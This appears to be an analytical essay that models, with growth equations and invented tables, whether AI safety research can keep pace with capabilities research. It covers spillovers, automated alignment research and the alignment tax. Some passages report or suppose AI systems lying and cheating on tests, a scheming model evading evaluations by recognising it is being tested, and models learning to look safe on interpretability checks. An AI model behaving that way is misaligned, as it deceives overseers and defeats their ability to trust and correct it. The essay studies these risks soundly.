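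### More safety knowledge each year, less at each level of capability

In the two examples with an inflow of 0.5, the return flow leaves safety knowledge higher in the same year but lower at the same level of capability. Both examples start from the same levels and are already on their long-run paths. Without a return flow, capability knowledge takes 20.8 years to grow eightfold, and safety knowledge grows 4.3-fold in that time. With the return flow, capability knowledge takes only 14.2 years to grow eightfold, but safety knowledge grows only 3.8-fold in that time. By year 20.8, safety knowledge has grown 7-fold with the return flow, but capability knowledge has by then grown more than eightfold.

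To judge whether safety research is sufficient, it is usually most important to compare safety knowledge at the same level of capability. Suppose that each doubling of capability knowledge requires 1.6 times as much safety knowledge to keep risk from rising. Safety knowledge grows by a factor of 1.62 per doubling without the return flow, which is just enough, but by only 1.55 with it. The return flow therefore causes safety research to fall slowly short of what is needed, even though it increases the amount of safety knowledge in every year.

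Spending longer at each level of capability can also be dangerous. Gan (2026) separates the risk that builds up each month people use a system from the risk of creating a more capable one (*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). A return flow gives safety researchers less time to prepare for each level, but it also leaves less time for something to go wrong at that level. If most of the danger came from long exposure to existing systems, faster progress could lower the total risk despite the lower pace ratio.

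### The units of safety knowledge

Matched growth still depends on how people measure knowledge. In these equations, squaring the index of safety knowledge halves β_S and φ_C but leaves φ_S unchanged, so whether φ_S is larger than β_S depends partly on the choice of index. The condition for explosive growth doesn't depend on that choice, because both sides of the inequality halve. A return flow lowers the pace ratio on any such index.

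Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, avoids the problem by measuring safety knowledge in terms of the danger it removes. The hazard is the chance per month that people irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they have not already lost it. Each unit of safety knowledge cuts the hazard by the same fraction, so people can work out how much they need if they know how dangerous an unprotected system would be. In a scenario based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Gan calculates that the final system's hazard would be about 57 times a proposed limit. Safety research would have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to meet the limit, which would take at least 17.2 months even if a company devoted all its computing power to safety.

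Gan uses a different equation for safety knowledge, in which a month of research at a given level of capability cuts the hazard by the same proportion however much safety researchers already know. If we treat the resulting protection as S, this corresponds to a β_S of zero, as in Romer's model. The general version lets the yield of safety research vary with capability, which allows for an inflow, but the baseline scenario holds the yield constant. The baseline therefore assumes neither diminishing returns, which is optimistic, nor an inflow, which is pessimistic.

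If the yield and the share of computing power are constant, the stock of safety knowledge at any level of capability depends only on how many months it took to reach that level. In the scenario, halving the share of computing power that goes to capabilities research postpones the final system from month 18 to month 22.1, giving safety researchers about four more months. Gan also considers cases in which safety work speeds up capabilities. A regulator loses little by fixing the shares before knowing how productive safety research will be, except in these cases. There, the regulator can misjudge the rule's drawbacks because safety work changes when new capabilities arrive.

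The weak point of these calculations is the yield, because, as Gan acknowledges, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. The units only show what researchers would have to measure.

### When the strengths of spillovers change

All the formulas so far treat the βs and φs as constants. They also multiply the two stocks together, which implies that, with any return flow, capabilities research produces nothing when safety knowledge is zero. That is plainly false, so the equations can only describe changes starting from the knowledge both fields already have.

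Even over that range, φ_S could fall. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which a program consists of two necessary steps, and AI helps speed up only one. As that step gets faster, the other takes up nearly all the running time, and further improvements to the first hardly matter. Safety research could run into the same problem. Better models might make experiments easier to run without making it easier to decide what to test or to know whether the result is reassuring. The inflow would then start strong and weaken later, and the pace ratio would fall with it.

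The strength of an inflow also depends on the receiving field's own investments. Li cites evidence that companies must invest in training and research facilities before they can use knowledge from elsewhere. Safety researchers who cannot run large models, or who lack the skills to adapt new training methods, will gain little from advances in either. Money for safety research can therefore raise φ_S as well as R_S.

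### When capability growth is explosive

Now suppose that capabilities research has the opposite of diminishing returns, so each proportional gain makes the next one easier. We can write this as β_C = −k, with k above zero. If there is no return flow, the equation for capability knowledge becomes

C′ = R_C × C^(1 + k)

The growth rate of capability knowledge, C, is R_C × C^k. This rate rises as C rises, so C reaches infinity in finite time even with a fixed research input. If safety research also has a fixed input and β_S is positive, how much safety knowledge exists by the time capability knowledge diverges?

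Dividing S′ by C′ removes time from the problem and gives the safety knowledge added per unit of capability knowledge:

dS/dC = (R_S / R_C) × S^(1 − β_S) × C^(φ_S − k − 1)

When φ_S and k differ, the solution is

S^(β_S) = constant + β_S × (R_S / R_C) × C^(φ_S − k) / (φ_S − k)

If φ_S is below k, the exponent on C on the right is negative, so that term shrinks to zero as capability knowledge grows. Safety knowledge then approaches a finite ceiling while capability knowledge grows without limit. If φ_S is above k, safety knowledge also grows without limit, in proportion to C raised to the exponent (φ_S − k) / β_S. This exponent is the pace ratio, and it is at least 1 only if φ_S is at least β_S + k.

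The table shows an example with k = 0.5 and β_S = 1. Both stocks start at 1 and initially grow by 50% a year. Capability knowledge reaches infinity after four years.

| Capability knowledge | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years elapsed | 0 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Safety knowledge if φ_S = 0.25 | 1 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Safety knowledge if φ_S = 0.5 | 1 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 7.9 | 14.8 |
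| Safety knowledge if φ_S = 1 | 1 | 5.3 | 19 | 62 | 1,999 |
| Safety knowledge if φ_S = 1.5 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the row with φ_S at 0.25, safety knowledge never passes 5. Growing capability knowledge makes safety researchers more productive, but its doubling time shrinks faster than their productivity rises. Under ordinary diminishing returns, the inflow at φ_S = 1 is strong enough for even a fixed safety team to match capabilities research. Here the same inflow leaves safety knowledge growing only half as fast as capability knowledge in the long run.

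A return flow from safety to capabilities would not help safety keep pace. If φ_S is below k, safety knowledge still has a ceiling, and capability knowledge diverges sooner. If φ_S is above k, the return flow lowers the long-run pace ratio to (φ_S − k) / (β_S + φ_C).

Growth can also explode because of the loop between the two fields, even if each has diminishing returns by itself. Safety knowledge then has no ceiling, because capability knowledge cannot diverge without it. With fixed inputs, the pace ratio settles at

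g_S / g_C = (β_C + φ_S) / (β_S + φ_C)

When the two βs are equal, safety research keeps pace in such an explosion only if the inflow is at least as strong as the return flow.

Capabilities research may not have reached self-sustaining acceleration. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that a one-point gain on an index of AI capability had been raising the productivity of AI research by about 9%, below the 15% needed for acceleration to sustain itself. But they found that the effect had been growing.

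### AI researchers in both fields

The usual reason for expecting an intelligence explosion is that AI systems will do the research. Those systems could also work on safety, so a fixed safety input is hard to reconcile with this expectation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes how recent models represent AI labour as the computing power devoted to research multiplied by the efficiency of the AI systems. If the systems become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

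Suppose a 1% gain in capability knowledge raises research input by a_C per cent in capabilities and by a_S per cent in safety. Let β_C now stand for the diminishing returns in capabilities research before we add AI labour. Then k equals a_C − β_C, so capability growth is explosive if AI labour more than offsets diminishing returns.

For safety research, AI labour is one more inflow, and a_S simply adds to φ_S. Safety knowledge has a ceiling only if φ_S + a_S is below k. To keep pace, safety research needs

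φ_S + a_S ≥ β_S + a_C − β_C

If AI labour is equally useful in both fields, a_S and a_C cancel. If the two fields also have equal diminishing returns, safety research keeps pace without any other inflow. In the table, an inflow of 0.5 left safety knowledge at 14.8 when capability knowledge reached a million. Adding an a_S of 1 raises the total inflow to 1.5, and safety knowledge also reaches a million.

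If AI labour is less useful for safety research than for capabilities research, the other inflows have to cover the difference, so with equal βs, φ_S must be at least a_C − a_S. The calculation also assumes companies keep giving safety research the same share of their AI labour. If that share falls as capability rises, a_S is smaller. Ord expects AI systems that improve their successors to speed up capabilities more than safety research. The view that capability progress advances safety research enough for it to keep pace depends largely on whether automated safety research can avoid this imbalance.

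### A minimum time for each generation

Ord also argues that infinite growth in finite time is less likely than the standard equations imply. Improvement is continuous in those equations, but in practice an AI system must exist before it can help build its successor, and training a model or making a new chip takes time. Ord calls the time for one cycle of this feedback loop the generation time. However large each improvement is, capability can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the generation time has a lower limit above zero, growth can still be faster than exponential, but capability stays finite at every date.

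A lower limit on generation time gives safety researchers at least that long with each generation of models, so safety knowledge no longer has a ceiling if there is any inflow. Suppose the generation time is fixed, safety research has a fixed human input, and each generation's gain in capability is proportional to C^(1 + k). Applying the safety equation within each generation then gives a long-run pace ratio of φ_S / (β_S × (1 + k)). With φ_S at 0.25, k at 0.5 and β_S at 1, the ratio is about 0.17, whereas it fell to zero with continuous improvement.

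Safety research still falls far behind in this example. It would need an inflow of 1.5 to match capabilities research, the same as before. A minimum generation time stops safety knowledge from stalling, but safety research can't keep pace if the inflow is weak.

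## The view that capability progress carries safety research with it

The companies that build the most capable models have long argued that safety research gains a lot from capability progress. They say safety researchers learn most from the best models available, and they expect those models to do more and more of the research. If they are right, one-way spillovers could be enough for safety research to keep pace, at least in the sense of growing at the same rate as capabilities.

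### What the companies claim

Anthropic said in 2023 that a major reason it exists is that "we believe it's necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems", meaning the most capable of their time. It accepted that small models might have been enough in principle, but argued that large models differ from them in kind and can change suddenly as they grow. It also acknowledged that building frontier models for the sake of safety may speed up the arrival of dangerous ones, while holding back may leave a company studying systems that no longer matter.

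OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar case that year in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He called it "a false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately and wrote, "Our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models." He added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needs to increase.

A strong correlation between the two kinds of progress would not make that ratio increase, since both can grow every year while safety falls behind. It is unclear which ratio Altman meant. The ratio of the two stocks increases only if the pace ratio is above 1, so matched growth would not be enough. If he meant the ratio of the growth rates, an increase from 0.2 to 0.3 would count, even though safety research would still be falling behind.

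In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it looks for safety methods "that become more effective as models become more capable". Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". Some had feared that large-scale training by reward would make models deceptive, and some early models trained this way did lie and cheat on tests. But Leike thinks each new generation has been better aligned than the last, according to *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. He does not expect this to continue unless people do the work, a warning quoted in another Transformer article, *No, alignment isn't solved*.

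Better models can help safety researchers in three ways: as something to study, as instruments and as labour.

### Models as something to study

Some failures appear only in capable models. Anthropic thought that many of the most serious ones might arise only in models near human level, and that researchers could make little progress on them without such models.

OpenAI describes such a case in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use, a model trained to work for long periods failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests based on the failures, and began monitoring the model's whole runs before restoring limited access.

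In the equations, this raises φ_S, because the same research effort yields more when there is more to discover. But it may do little to make safety knowledge sufficient. OpenAI's researchers learned about the new failures from the same model that created the need to understand them. When a capability gain brings both a new problem and the means of studying it, safety knowledge grows, but so does the amount needed.

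Researchers don't always have to wait for the more capable model, either. Anthropic proposed deliberately training harmful tendencies, such as deception, into small models to study them before they appear in larger ones. It said it would not do this with models capable of serious harm. So even a company founded on the need for frontier research prefers weaker models for some of the most dangerous experiments.

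### Models as instruments

AI systems already do many routine jobs in safety research. Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) lists several: grading other models' answers during training, labeling their neurons, checking their written reasoning for signs of cheating, and searching transcripts for models that only pretend to share their developers' aims.

Some safety methods work only with a capable model, and Anthropic gives two examples. In Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against a list of written principles, which reduces the need for human judgements. In debate, two models argue opposite sides to help a person decide which side is right. More broadly, Anthropic hopes to turn a small amount of careful human supervision into a large amount of AI supervision.

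Better instruments also raise φ_S. If φ_S is 0.3, each doubling of capability knowledge makes safety researchers about 23% more productive. But φ_S could fall over time. Once a model can sort transcripts as well as the best human reader, an even better model adds little to that job, so researchers have to find new uses for it.

### Models as labour

Instruments make each hour of research more productive, whereas AI systems that do research add hours, which raises R_S. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of people holds back alignment research, because there are far more promising ideas than researchers to pursue them.

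AI labour could greatly expand the safety workforce. By Transformer's figures, about 600 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2025. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that if AI systems matched human experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. If just 1% of one million worked on safety, that would be 10,000, or about 17 times the 2025 number.

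In the equations, R_S then grows with C, and a_S measures how strongly. The value of a_S is close to zero while people do nearly all the work and rises as AI systems take over more of it.

Carlsmith expects AI labour to speed up capabilities research massively, and he argues for using it on safety research too. If safety research still depended on people, who are slow and few, he argues that it would probably fall disastrously behind unless the remaining safety problems were easy or developers held back a great deal.

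Some critics reply that people must solve alignment first, because they can't trust an unaligned system to solve it for them. Carlsmith answers in a companion essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He proposes building an automated researcher, a system that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence, because a safe superintelligence would itself be such a system. So if people could build a safe superintelligence unaided, they could also build the automated researcher first and have its help with the rest. The argument doesn't show that people can build the automated researcher.

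Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety greatly but, given suitable precautions, can't yet overpower humanity. He suggests that if developers can manage only a limited slowdown, this may be the best time for it, because AI labour would get more safety research done in each month gained. He is not sure that the sweet spot exists or would last long enough to be useful.

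His argument also suggests that a_S depends on safety knowledge. Developers can delegate safety research only to systems they can trust or contain. If safety knowledge lags too far behind, they can't safely use their newest systems for this work, and a_S falls just when they most need help with safety research. A model with a constant a_S leaves out this danger.

### How developers divide the labour

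The same AI systems can do capabilities research, and companies have strong reasons to use them for it. Chan and colleagues point out that AI research is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, and gives companies that automate it a competitive advantage. They cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

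None of these writers puts the argument into equations, but the growth model from the previous section can be extended to cover it. Suppose AI systems do the research in both fields and the total computing power for research grows at a rate r. As before, a_C is the counterpart of a_S for capabilities research. Let d be the percentage by which safety's share of the computing power falls when capability knowledge rises by 1%. If that share is small and there is no return flow, balanced growth requires

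(β_C − a_C) g_C = r

β_S g_S = r + (φ_S + a_S − d) g_C

If both βs are 1, combining these equations gives the pace ratio:

g_S / g_C = 1 + φ_S − (a_C − a_S) − d

Safety research therefore keeps pace if φ_S is at least (a_C − a_S) + d. In other words, the benefit of better models to study and better instruments has to make up for both AI labour growing less useful for safety than for capabilities and safety getting a smaller share of that labour. The same condition applies when capability growth is explosive.

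The table shows invented examples in which computing power grows by 10% a year, φ_S is 0.3 and a_C is 0.5, so capability knowledge grows by 20% a year.

| Labour in safety research | Growth of safety knowledge | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|
| People only, with staff growing by 2% a year | 8% | 0.40 |
| AI labour with a constant share, a_S = 0.5 | 26% | 1.30 |
| AI labour with a constant share, a_S = 0.25 | 21% | 1.05 |
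| AI labour whose share falls by a quarter per doubling of capability, a_S = 0.5 | 18% | 0.88 |
| AI labour whose share falls by a quarter per doubling of capability, a_S = 0.25 | 13% | 0.63 |

The first two rows show why Carlsmith considers AI labour so important, but the fourth shows how easily safety research could lose the advantage. In that row, safety's AI workforce grows by half each time capability knowledge doubles, so a company could truthfully report that it was putting more labour into safety than ever. Even so, safety's share would drop from 10% to about 4% in ten years, and safety research would fall behind.

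If safety research gets a constant share of research labour, the size of that share doesn't affect the long-run pace ratio, but it matters a great deal for whether there is enough safety knowledge. In the second row, raising the share from 1% to 10% eventually gives roughly ten times as much safety knowledge at each level of capability. Capabilities research loses only about a tenth of its labour and reaches each level about a year later. The best reply to the allocation objection is therefore that, if AI labour is abundant, a large increase in safety research slows capabilities research only slightly.

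Companies also have commercial reasons to pay for some of this work. Transformer quotes Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, who says that a business buying AI for all its staff needs the AI to tell them the truth. But customers have less reason to pay for research on failures that have not happened yet.

Carlsmith, too, worries that developers will invest too little in safety. He adds that AI systems may become able to automate capabilities research long before they can automate safety research, leaving too little time afterwards. He therefore still thinks it is very important that developers be able to slow down. Capability progress can provide the labour, but d depends on what companies and governments decide.

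### Work that is hard to check

Even with a fair share of the labour, safety research might benefit less from it than capabilities research, because safety results are often harder to check. Carlsmith divides research into three kinds. Some work aims only to improve a number, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text. In ordinary empirical science, researchers have to interpret their results, but they can test their interpretations with more experiments. In conceptual research, such as deciding which future dangers matter most, people can only think and argue. Safety and capabilities research both include the first two kinds, but Carlsmith worries most about the conceptual part of alignment research.

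*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) develops the objection most fully. Capabilities researchers can usually train a model, measure its performance and try again. Safety researchers want to know whether a model would do something catastrophic if it had the chance, but they can't test this by giving it the chance. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests in artificial settings, and judge what it implies about the real world.

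People make such judgements badly too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers' mistakes to be harder to find. Training a model on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Models also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make or look for. For example, an AI researcher might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming (pursuing a hidden goal), which could alert the model under test.

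Even correct results can support a false conclusion if they share a weakness. Suppose ten tests would each miss a scheming model one time in five. If the misses are independent, all ten tests miss it about one time in ten million. But if the model escapes every test in the same way, by recognising that it is being tested, they all miss it one time in five. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI-generated evidence is especially likely to share weaknesses, because copies of the same model have the same training.

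This objection can enter the equations in two ways. First, slow checking lowers a_S. If a project takes 80 hours of research and 20 hours of checking, and AI does all the research instantly, the human checkers can complete five times as many projects. Faster AI research can't raise that limit, so the labour in safety research then grows only as fast as the number of checkers. Second, if checkers approve work they can't judge, a_S looks high, but some of the new "knowledge" is false. The measured pace ratio could exceed 1 while actual safety knowledge fell behind. Bowkis and colleagues warn that developers might then release a dangerous system that they believe is safe.

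In the classic reply, Leike, then at OpenAI, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. If so, people can supervise far more research than they could do themselves. Leike's claim is plausible for code or a well-designed experiment, but less convincing for the judgements that concern Bowkis and colleagues, who chose them because people often get them wrong. Carlsmith adds that reviewers usually have reason to believe that a human colleague is trying to do good research, but may not have the same evidence about an AI system.

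Another reply is that capabilities research has this problem too. A model that cheats on programming tests is a nuisance in either field, and companies that want to automate biology or business strategy will need ways to check work that has no simple score. Carlsmith therefore expects them to put a lot of effort into solving it. If the difficulty of checking work lowers a_C and a_S equally, the pace ratio stays the same. But he also points out that solutions from other fields might come too late, after the automation of capabilities research has used up most of the available time.

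His main reply is to start with safety research that people can check. AI systems could run many experiments on interpretability, detecting deception, and ways for people and AI to check difficult work together. Developers could then use the results to automate conceptual research more safely. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) proposes a similar route. It describes AI agents that looked for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. If these methods worked across many domains, developers could use them to train AI researchers to evaluate work that has no simple score.

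AI agents have already beaten human researchers at this problem and some other safety problems with clear scores. But in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) say that such problems are comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark measures whether a solution works. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that success on them guarantees success elsewhere. Developers would have to predict how well an AI researcher's good judgement carries over from work they can check to work they can't, a prediction they couldn't directly test.

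The capability-driven view is therefore much better supported for safety research with measurable results than for research that depends on judgement. If developers need both kinds to know that a system is safe, the slower kind holds them back. Suppose measurable safety research has a pace ratio of 1.3, as in the second row of the table, while research that depends on judgement still relies on people and has a ratio of 0.4. Safety researchers would then produce more and more test results, but developers would increasingly lack the understanding to interpret them.

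## The view that safety research must also feed capabilities

With only a one-way spillover, safety research depends on how much labour and computing power companies choose to give it. Most people who favour two-way transfer argue that safety work attracts more money and staff when it makes models more useful, and that developers are then more likely to adopt it. Few of them claim that a return flow to capabilities research is strictly necessary, and the growth theorem would not support that claim, because capabilities research very likely has a self-spillover.

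Eric Chu's essay *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* is typical of this view. Chu thinks incentives make capabilities research inevitable, or at least hard to slow, and gives researchers on each side reasons to follow the other's work. Alignment work offers capabilities researchers less crowded topics, basic problems such as learning from only a few human judgements, and ideas that improve their models. It can also make it possible to launch a product. Alignment researchers need to follow capabilities work because new kinds of model require new tests and longer inputs allow new attacks. Their methods also have more impact if a leading model uses them.

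Several of these benefits are inflows, which safety researchers could enjoy even if no knowledge flowed back to capabilities research. Launching a product and getting a method into a leading model concern money and adoption rather than knowledge spillovers.

### A negative alignment tax

According to the EA Forum's entry on the alignment tax, Paul Christiano distinguished between getting developers to accept the tax and finding ways to reduce it. In *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), AE Studio, a company that offers alignment research to government and national-security clients, suggested that the tax could fall below zero, meaning that the properties that make a system aligned would also make it more capable. Developers would adopt a method that achieved this out of self-interest, whereas a method that reduces performance needs regulation or goodwill. AE Studio calls the idea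 "fairly speculative and optimistic" and acknowledges that robust techniques of this kind don't yet exist.

The best argument for this view is that companies might have gained the same capability without the safety research. Suppose two training methods would give a company the same capability, but one also makes the model more honest. If the company chooses that one, safety improves and capability arrives no sooner than it would have anyway. φ_C should therefore count only the capability that safety research adds beyond what companies would have found by other means, which could be much less than the total.

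The evidence for a negative tax is weaker. AE Studio points out that GPT-4 is both safer and more useful than GPT-4-base, the same model before its final training. Commenters replied that the final training teaches the model both to answer questions and to refuse dangerous ones. A fairer comparison would be with a GPT-4 trained only to be helpful, and one commenter very much doubted that such a model would be less capable than GPT-4.

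Studies disagree about the size of the alignment tax. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. The survey adds that methods for limiting the damage still left a small loss. Yet AE Studio's follow-up essay, *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* (2025), lists the paper by Lin and colleagues among ten examples of alignment as a competitive advantage. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding synthetic text to a model's training data improved its alignment with only a marginal effect on general capabilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

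A safe system can be harder to build than a dangerous one even if the average safety project makes AI more useful. Suppose developers need ten years to build a dangerous system and twelve to build a safe one. Safety research that speeds up all AI development might cut these times to seven and nine years. The tax would be negative in the sense that safety work had helped capabilities, but the dangerous system would still arrive two years before the safe one.

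### Technologies that make each other worth improving

*General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992; journal version 1995) presents an economic model of how two sectors can encourage each other's research. A general purpose technology, such as the semiconductor, is one that many industries build on. Better chips make it more profitable to design better phones, and better phones increase what a chipmaker can earn from improving its chips. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call this relationship innovational complementarity.

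They show that it tends to produce too little research. Each side gets only part of the benefit from its own improvements, so it stops investing too early, which discourages the other side. Phone makers also benefit from one another's sales, which help pay for chips they can all use, but no phone maker takes into account how its own sales help the others.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose one side improves the general technology by z and the other improves one application by T. They split the joint revenue, z + T + bzT, equally, and each pays for its own improvement, z²/2 or T²/2. If b is zero, neither improvement affects the return on the other, and each side chooses an improvement of 0.5, half of what would be best for the two together. If b is 0.5, each side chooses 0.67, but the best level rises from 1 to 2, so each reaches only a third of it.

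Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's argument is easy to extend to AI, though they were not writing about it. A hospital gets more from a capable model if the model is also reliable, so progress in either capability or safety increases demand for the other. Useful safety research can therefore bring more money to capabilities research too.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds a similar shortfall in a model of the AI industry. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The firms bear the cost of the language model's mistakes, so a safer one is worth more to them, and the provider receives part of that value through its fees. Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, but the provider may invest too little. Suppose the provider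 has half of the bargaining power and charges by subscription, and its safety data's usefulness to the firms grows with the square root of the amount collected. By Tsoy's formulas, if the firms also invest in safety themselves, the provider collects only a quarter as much data as would be best for the industry.

### Knowledge and resources

Safety research can have two effects that are easy to confuse. It can teach capabilities researchers something that speeds up their work. This is the knowledge channel, and φ_C measures its strength. Safety research can also bring money and people into its own field. This resource channel raises r_S if the extra growth lasts.

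Suppose interpretability researchers find out how a model stores facts. If another team uses the finding to train a stronger model, but the interpretability team gets no more staff, only the knowledge channel operates. If a bank buys an interpretability tool to explain its lending decisions, and the developer uses the proceeds to hire more interpretability researchers, the resource channel operates, even if the tool doesn't help anyone build a stronger model.

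Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, appealed to the resource channel in an April 2025 essay. He wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, especially in industries that highly value explanations. He told competitors who didn't want this, "you too should invest more in interpretability!"

Adoption can bring in resources, because companies may hire people to improve methods they already use. It also affects whether one-way spillovers are enough, since safety knowledge doesn't protect anyone unless developers apply it. *Alignment Pretraining* argues for methods with a low alignment tax, or loss of capability, because developers are more likely to adopt a technique that is simple to add and reduces capability only slightly. That is a good reason to want a low tax, but a tax of zero would encourage adoption nearly as well as a negative one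 (a capability gain), unless competition is so fierce that developers adopt only what gives them an advantage.

### How much extra research the return flow must attract

A return flow of knowledge from safety to capabilities cannot by itself help safety research keep pace, because on a balanced path it lowers the pace ratio or at best leaves it unchanged. In the earlier example, capabilities input grew by 10% a year and safety input by 2%, both βs were 1, and the inflow was 0.5. Adding a return flow of 0.5 lowered the ratio from 0.70 to 0.64.

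To restore the ratio, safety input has to grow faster. If p is the original pace ratio, solving the pace-ratio formula for r_S gives

required r_S = original r_S / (1 − p × φ_C / β_C)

With p at 0.70 and φ_C at 0.5, this is 2% / 0.65, or about 3.1% a year. The table repeats the calculation for other strengths of the return flow. Its last column shows the growth safety research needs to match capabilities research.

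| Return flow φ_C | Safety input growth for a ratio of 0.70 | Safety input growth for a ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| 0.25 | 2.4% | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 10% |
| 1 | 6.7% | No rate is enough |

The extra growth needed for a ratio of 0.70 is modest unless the return flow is very strong. At 2% a year, a safety team of 100 would reach 122 people after ten years, and at 3.1% it would reach 136. But restoring the ratio only undoes the harm from the return flow, so safety research has to attract more people than this to gain from two-way transfer.

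The table also assumes that the extra resources go only to safety. In the reference case of Gan's model of a single AI developer, 50% of computing power goes to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. A developer that spent new revenue in these proportions would buy ten times as much computing power for capabilities research as for safety research. This could still restore the ratio, because equal percentage increases add the same number of points to the growth rates of both inputs, and that is a proportionally larger gain for safety, whose input was growing more slowly. In the example, adding about 1.6 points to both rates brings the ratio back to 0.70. But capability knowledge then grows by 17.8% a year, compared with 14.7% with the return flow alone and 10% without it, so safety researchers would have much less time to prepare for each level of capability.

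The case for two-way transfer therefore depends on safety work bringing staff and money back to safety research. It is strongest for safety work that customers will pay for but that teaches capabilities researchers little, and weakest for work that speeds up capabilities research without bringing back any staff or money.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

Researchers could test the resource channel by tracking the people and computing power devoted to a safety topic before and after it becomes commercially useful, then comparing the change with that in similar topics that stayed unprofitable. They would need to find out where the new staff came from, because moving people from one safety topic to another leaves r_S unchanged. They would also need to check what the new staff do, because a company might hire fifty people to apply RLHF to its products without any of them working to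 prevent serious harm.

Interpretability is a promising example. In February 2026, Goodfire announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* that it had raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation to develop and sell interpretability tools. It had used these tools to halve a language model's rate of hallucinations (false statements that the model presents as fact) and to find a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. Investors will pay for this kind of research when it has other uses. However, Goodfire doesn't say in the announcement how much of the money will go to safety. A single funding round also raises the level of research input without necessarily making it grow faster every year.

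Publication records fit the theory only loosely. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were on human feedback, which also makes models more helpful. Two were on making models forget dangerous knowledge, and none were on controlling models that may be misaligned. Delaney and colleagues thought these last two topics would add little to a product's usefulness beyond allowing wider deployment. But there were also no papers on safe interaction between AI systems, which they expected to be commercially valuable. Even a perfect match would show only which safety topics companies prefer, not whether usefulness increases the total amount of safety research.

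### Whether the money goes to the problems that matter most

Customers pay to avoid failures they notice. Tsoy's model covers errors such as toxic or unqualified advice and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Companies would find it harder to charge for reducing those risks.

Delaney and colleagues expected three topics to remain unattractive to companies: AI systems that are safe by design, interactions between AI systems, and model organisms (simple models with deliberately trained faults). Model organisms add little to a product, may alarm the public, and could expose a company to legal claims by showing that it knew of a danger. But researchers at Anthropic pioneered work on model organisms, so profit isn't the only motive.

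Other surveys find a similar concentration. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from leading companies and universities. Company research focused increasingly on alignment and pre-release testing, and less on problems that arise in use, such as bias. The paper attributes this shift to concern about existential risk as well as commercial pressure, so some of the narrowing may reflect a judgement about which dangers are worst. *Brainrot* (2026) suggests that companies favour areas where they expect quick progress, which builds trust in their products, but this claim is based largely on its authors' impressions.

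Commercial use can also make a safety tool less reliable as a check. Amodei wants to use interpretability to test models after other methods have trained them. He warns against training important models directly on interpretability results, because a model could then learn to look safe on interpretability tests without being safe. Goodfire halved hallucinations by using interpretability in training. This may be a good way to reduce hallucinations, but a developer that trains a model this way needs another, independent check on it.

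Delaney and colleagues note that companies may withhold safety findings that would help competitors build more capable systems. This reduces how much safety research contributes to capabilities work in the rest of the industry, but it also keeps the findings from safety researchers elsewhere.

If commercial funding goes only to some safety topics, the others can fall short even when safety research as a whole grows fast enough. Suppose total safety input grows by the required 3.1% a year, but all the growth goes to work that customers value, and the teams on other problems stay the same size. If those teams rely on the inflow from capabilities research, their long-run pace ratio is only 0.50, compared with 0.70 for safety research as a whole.

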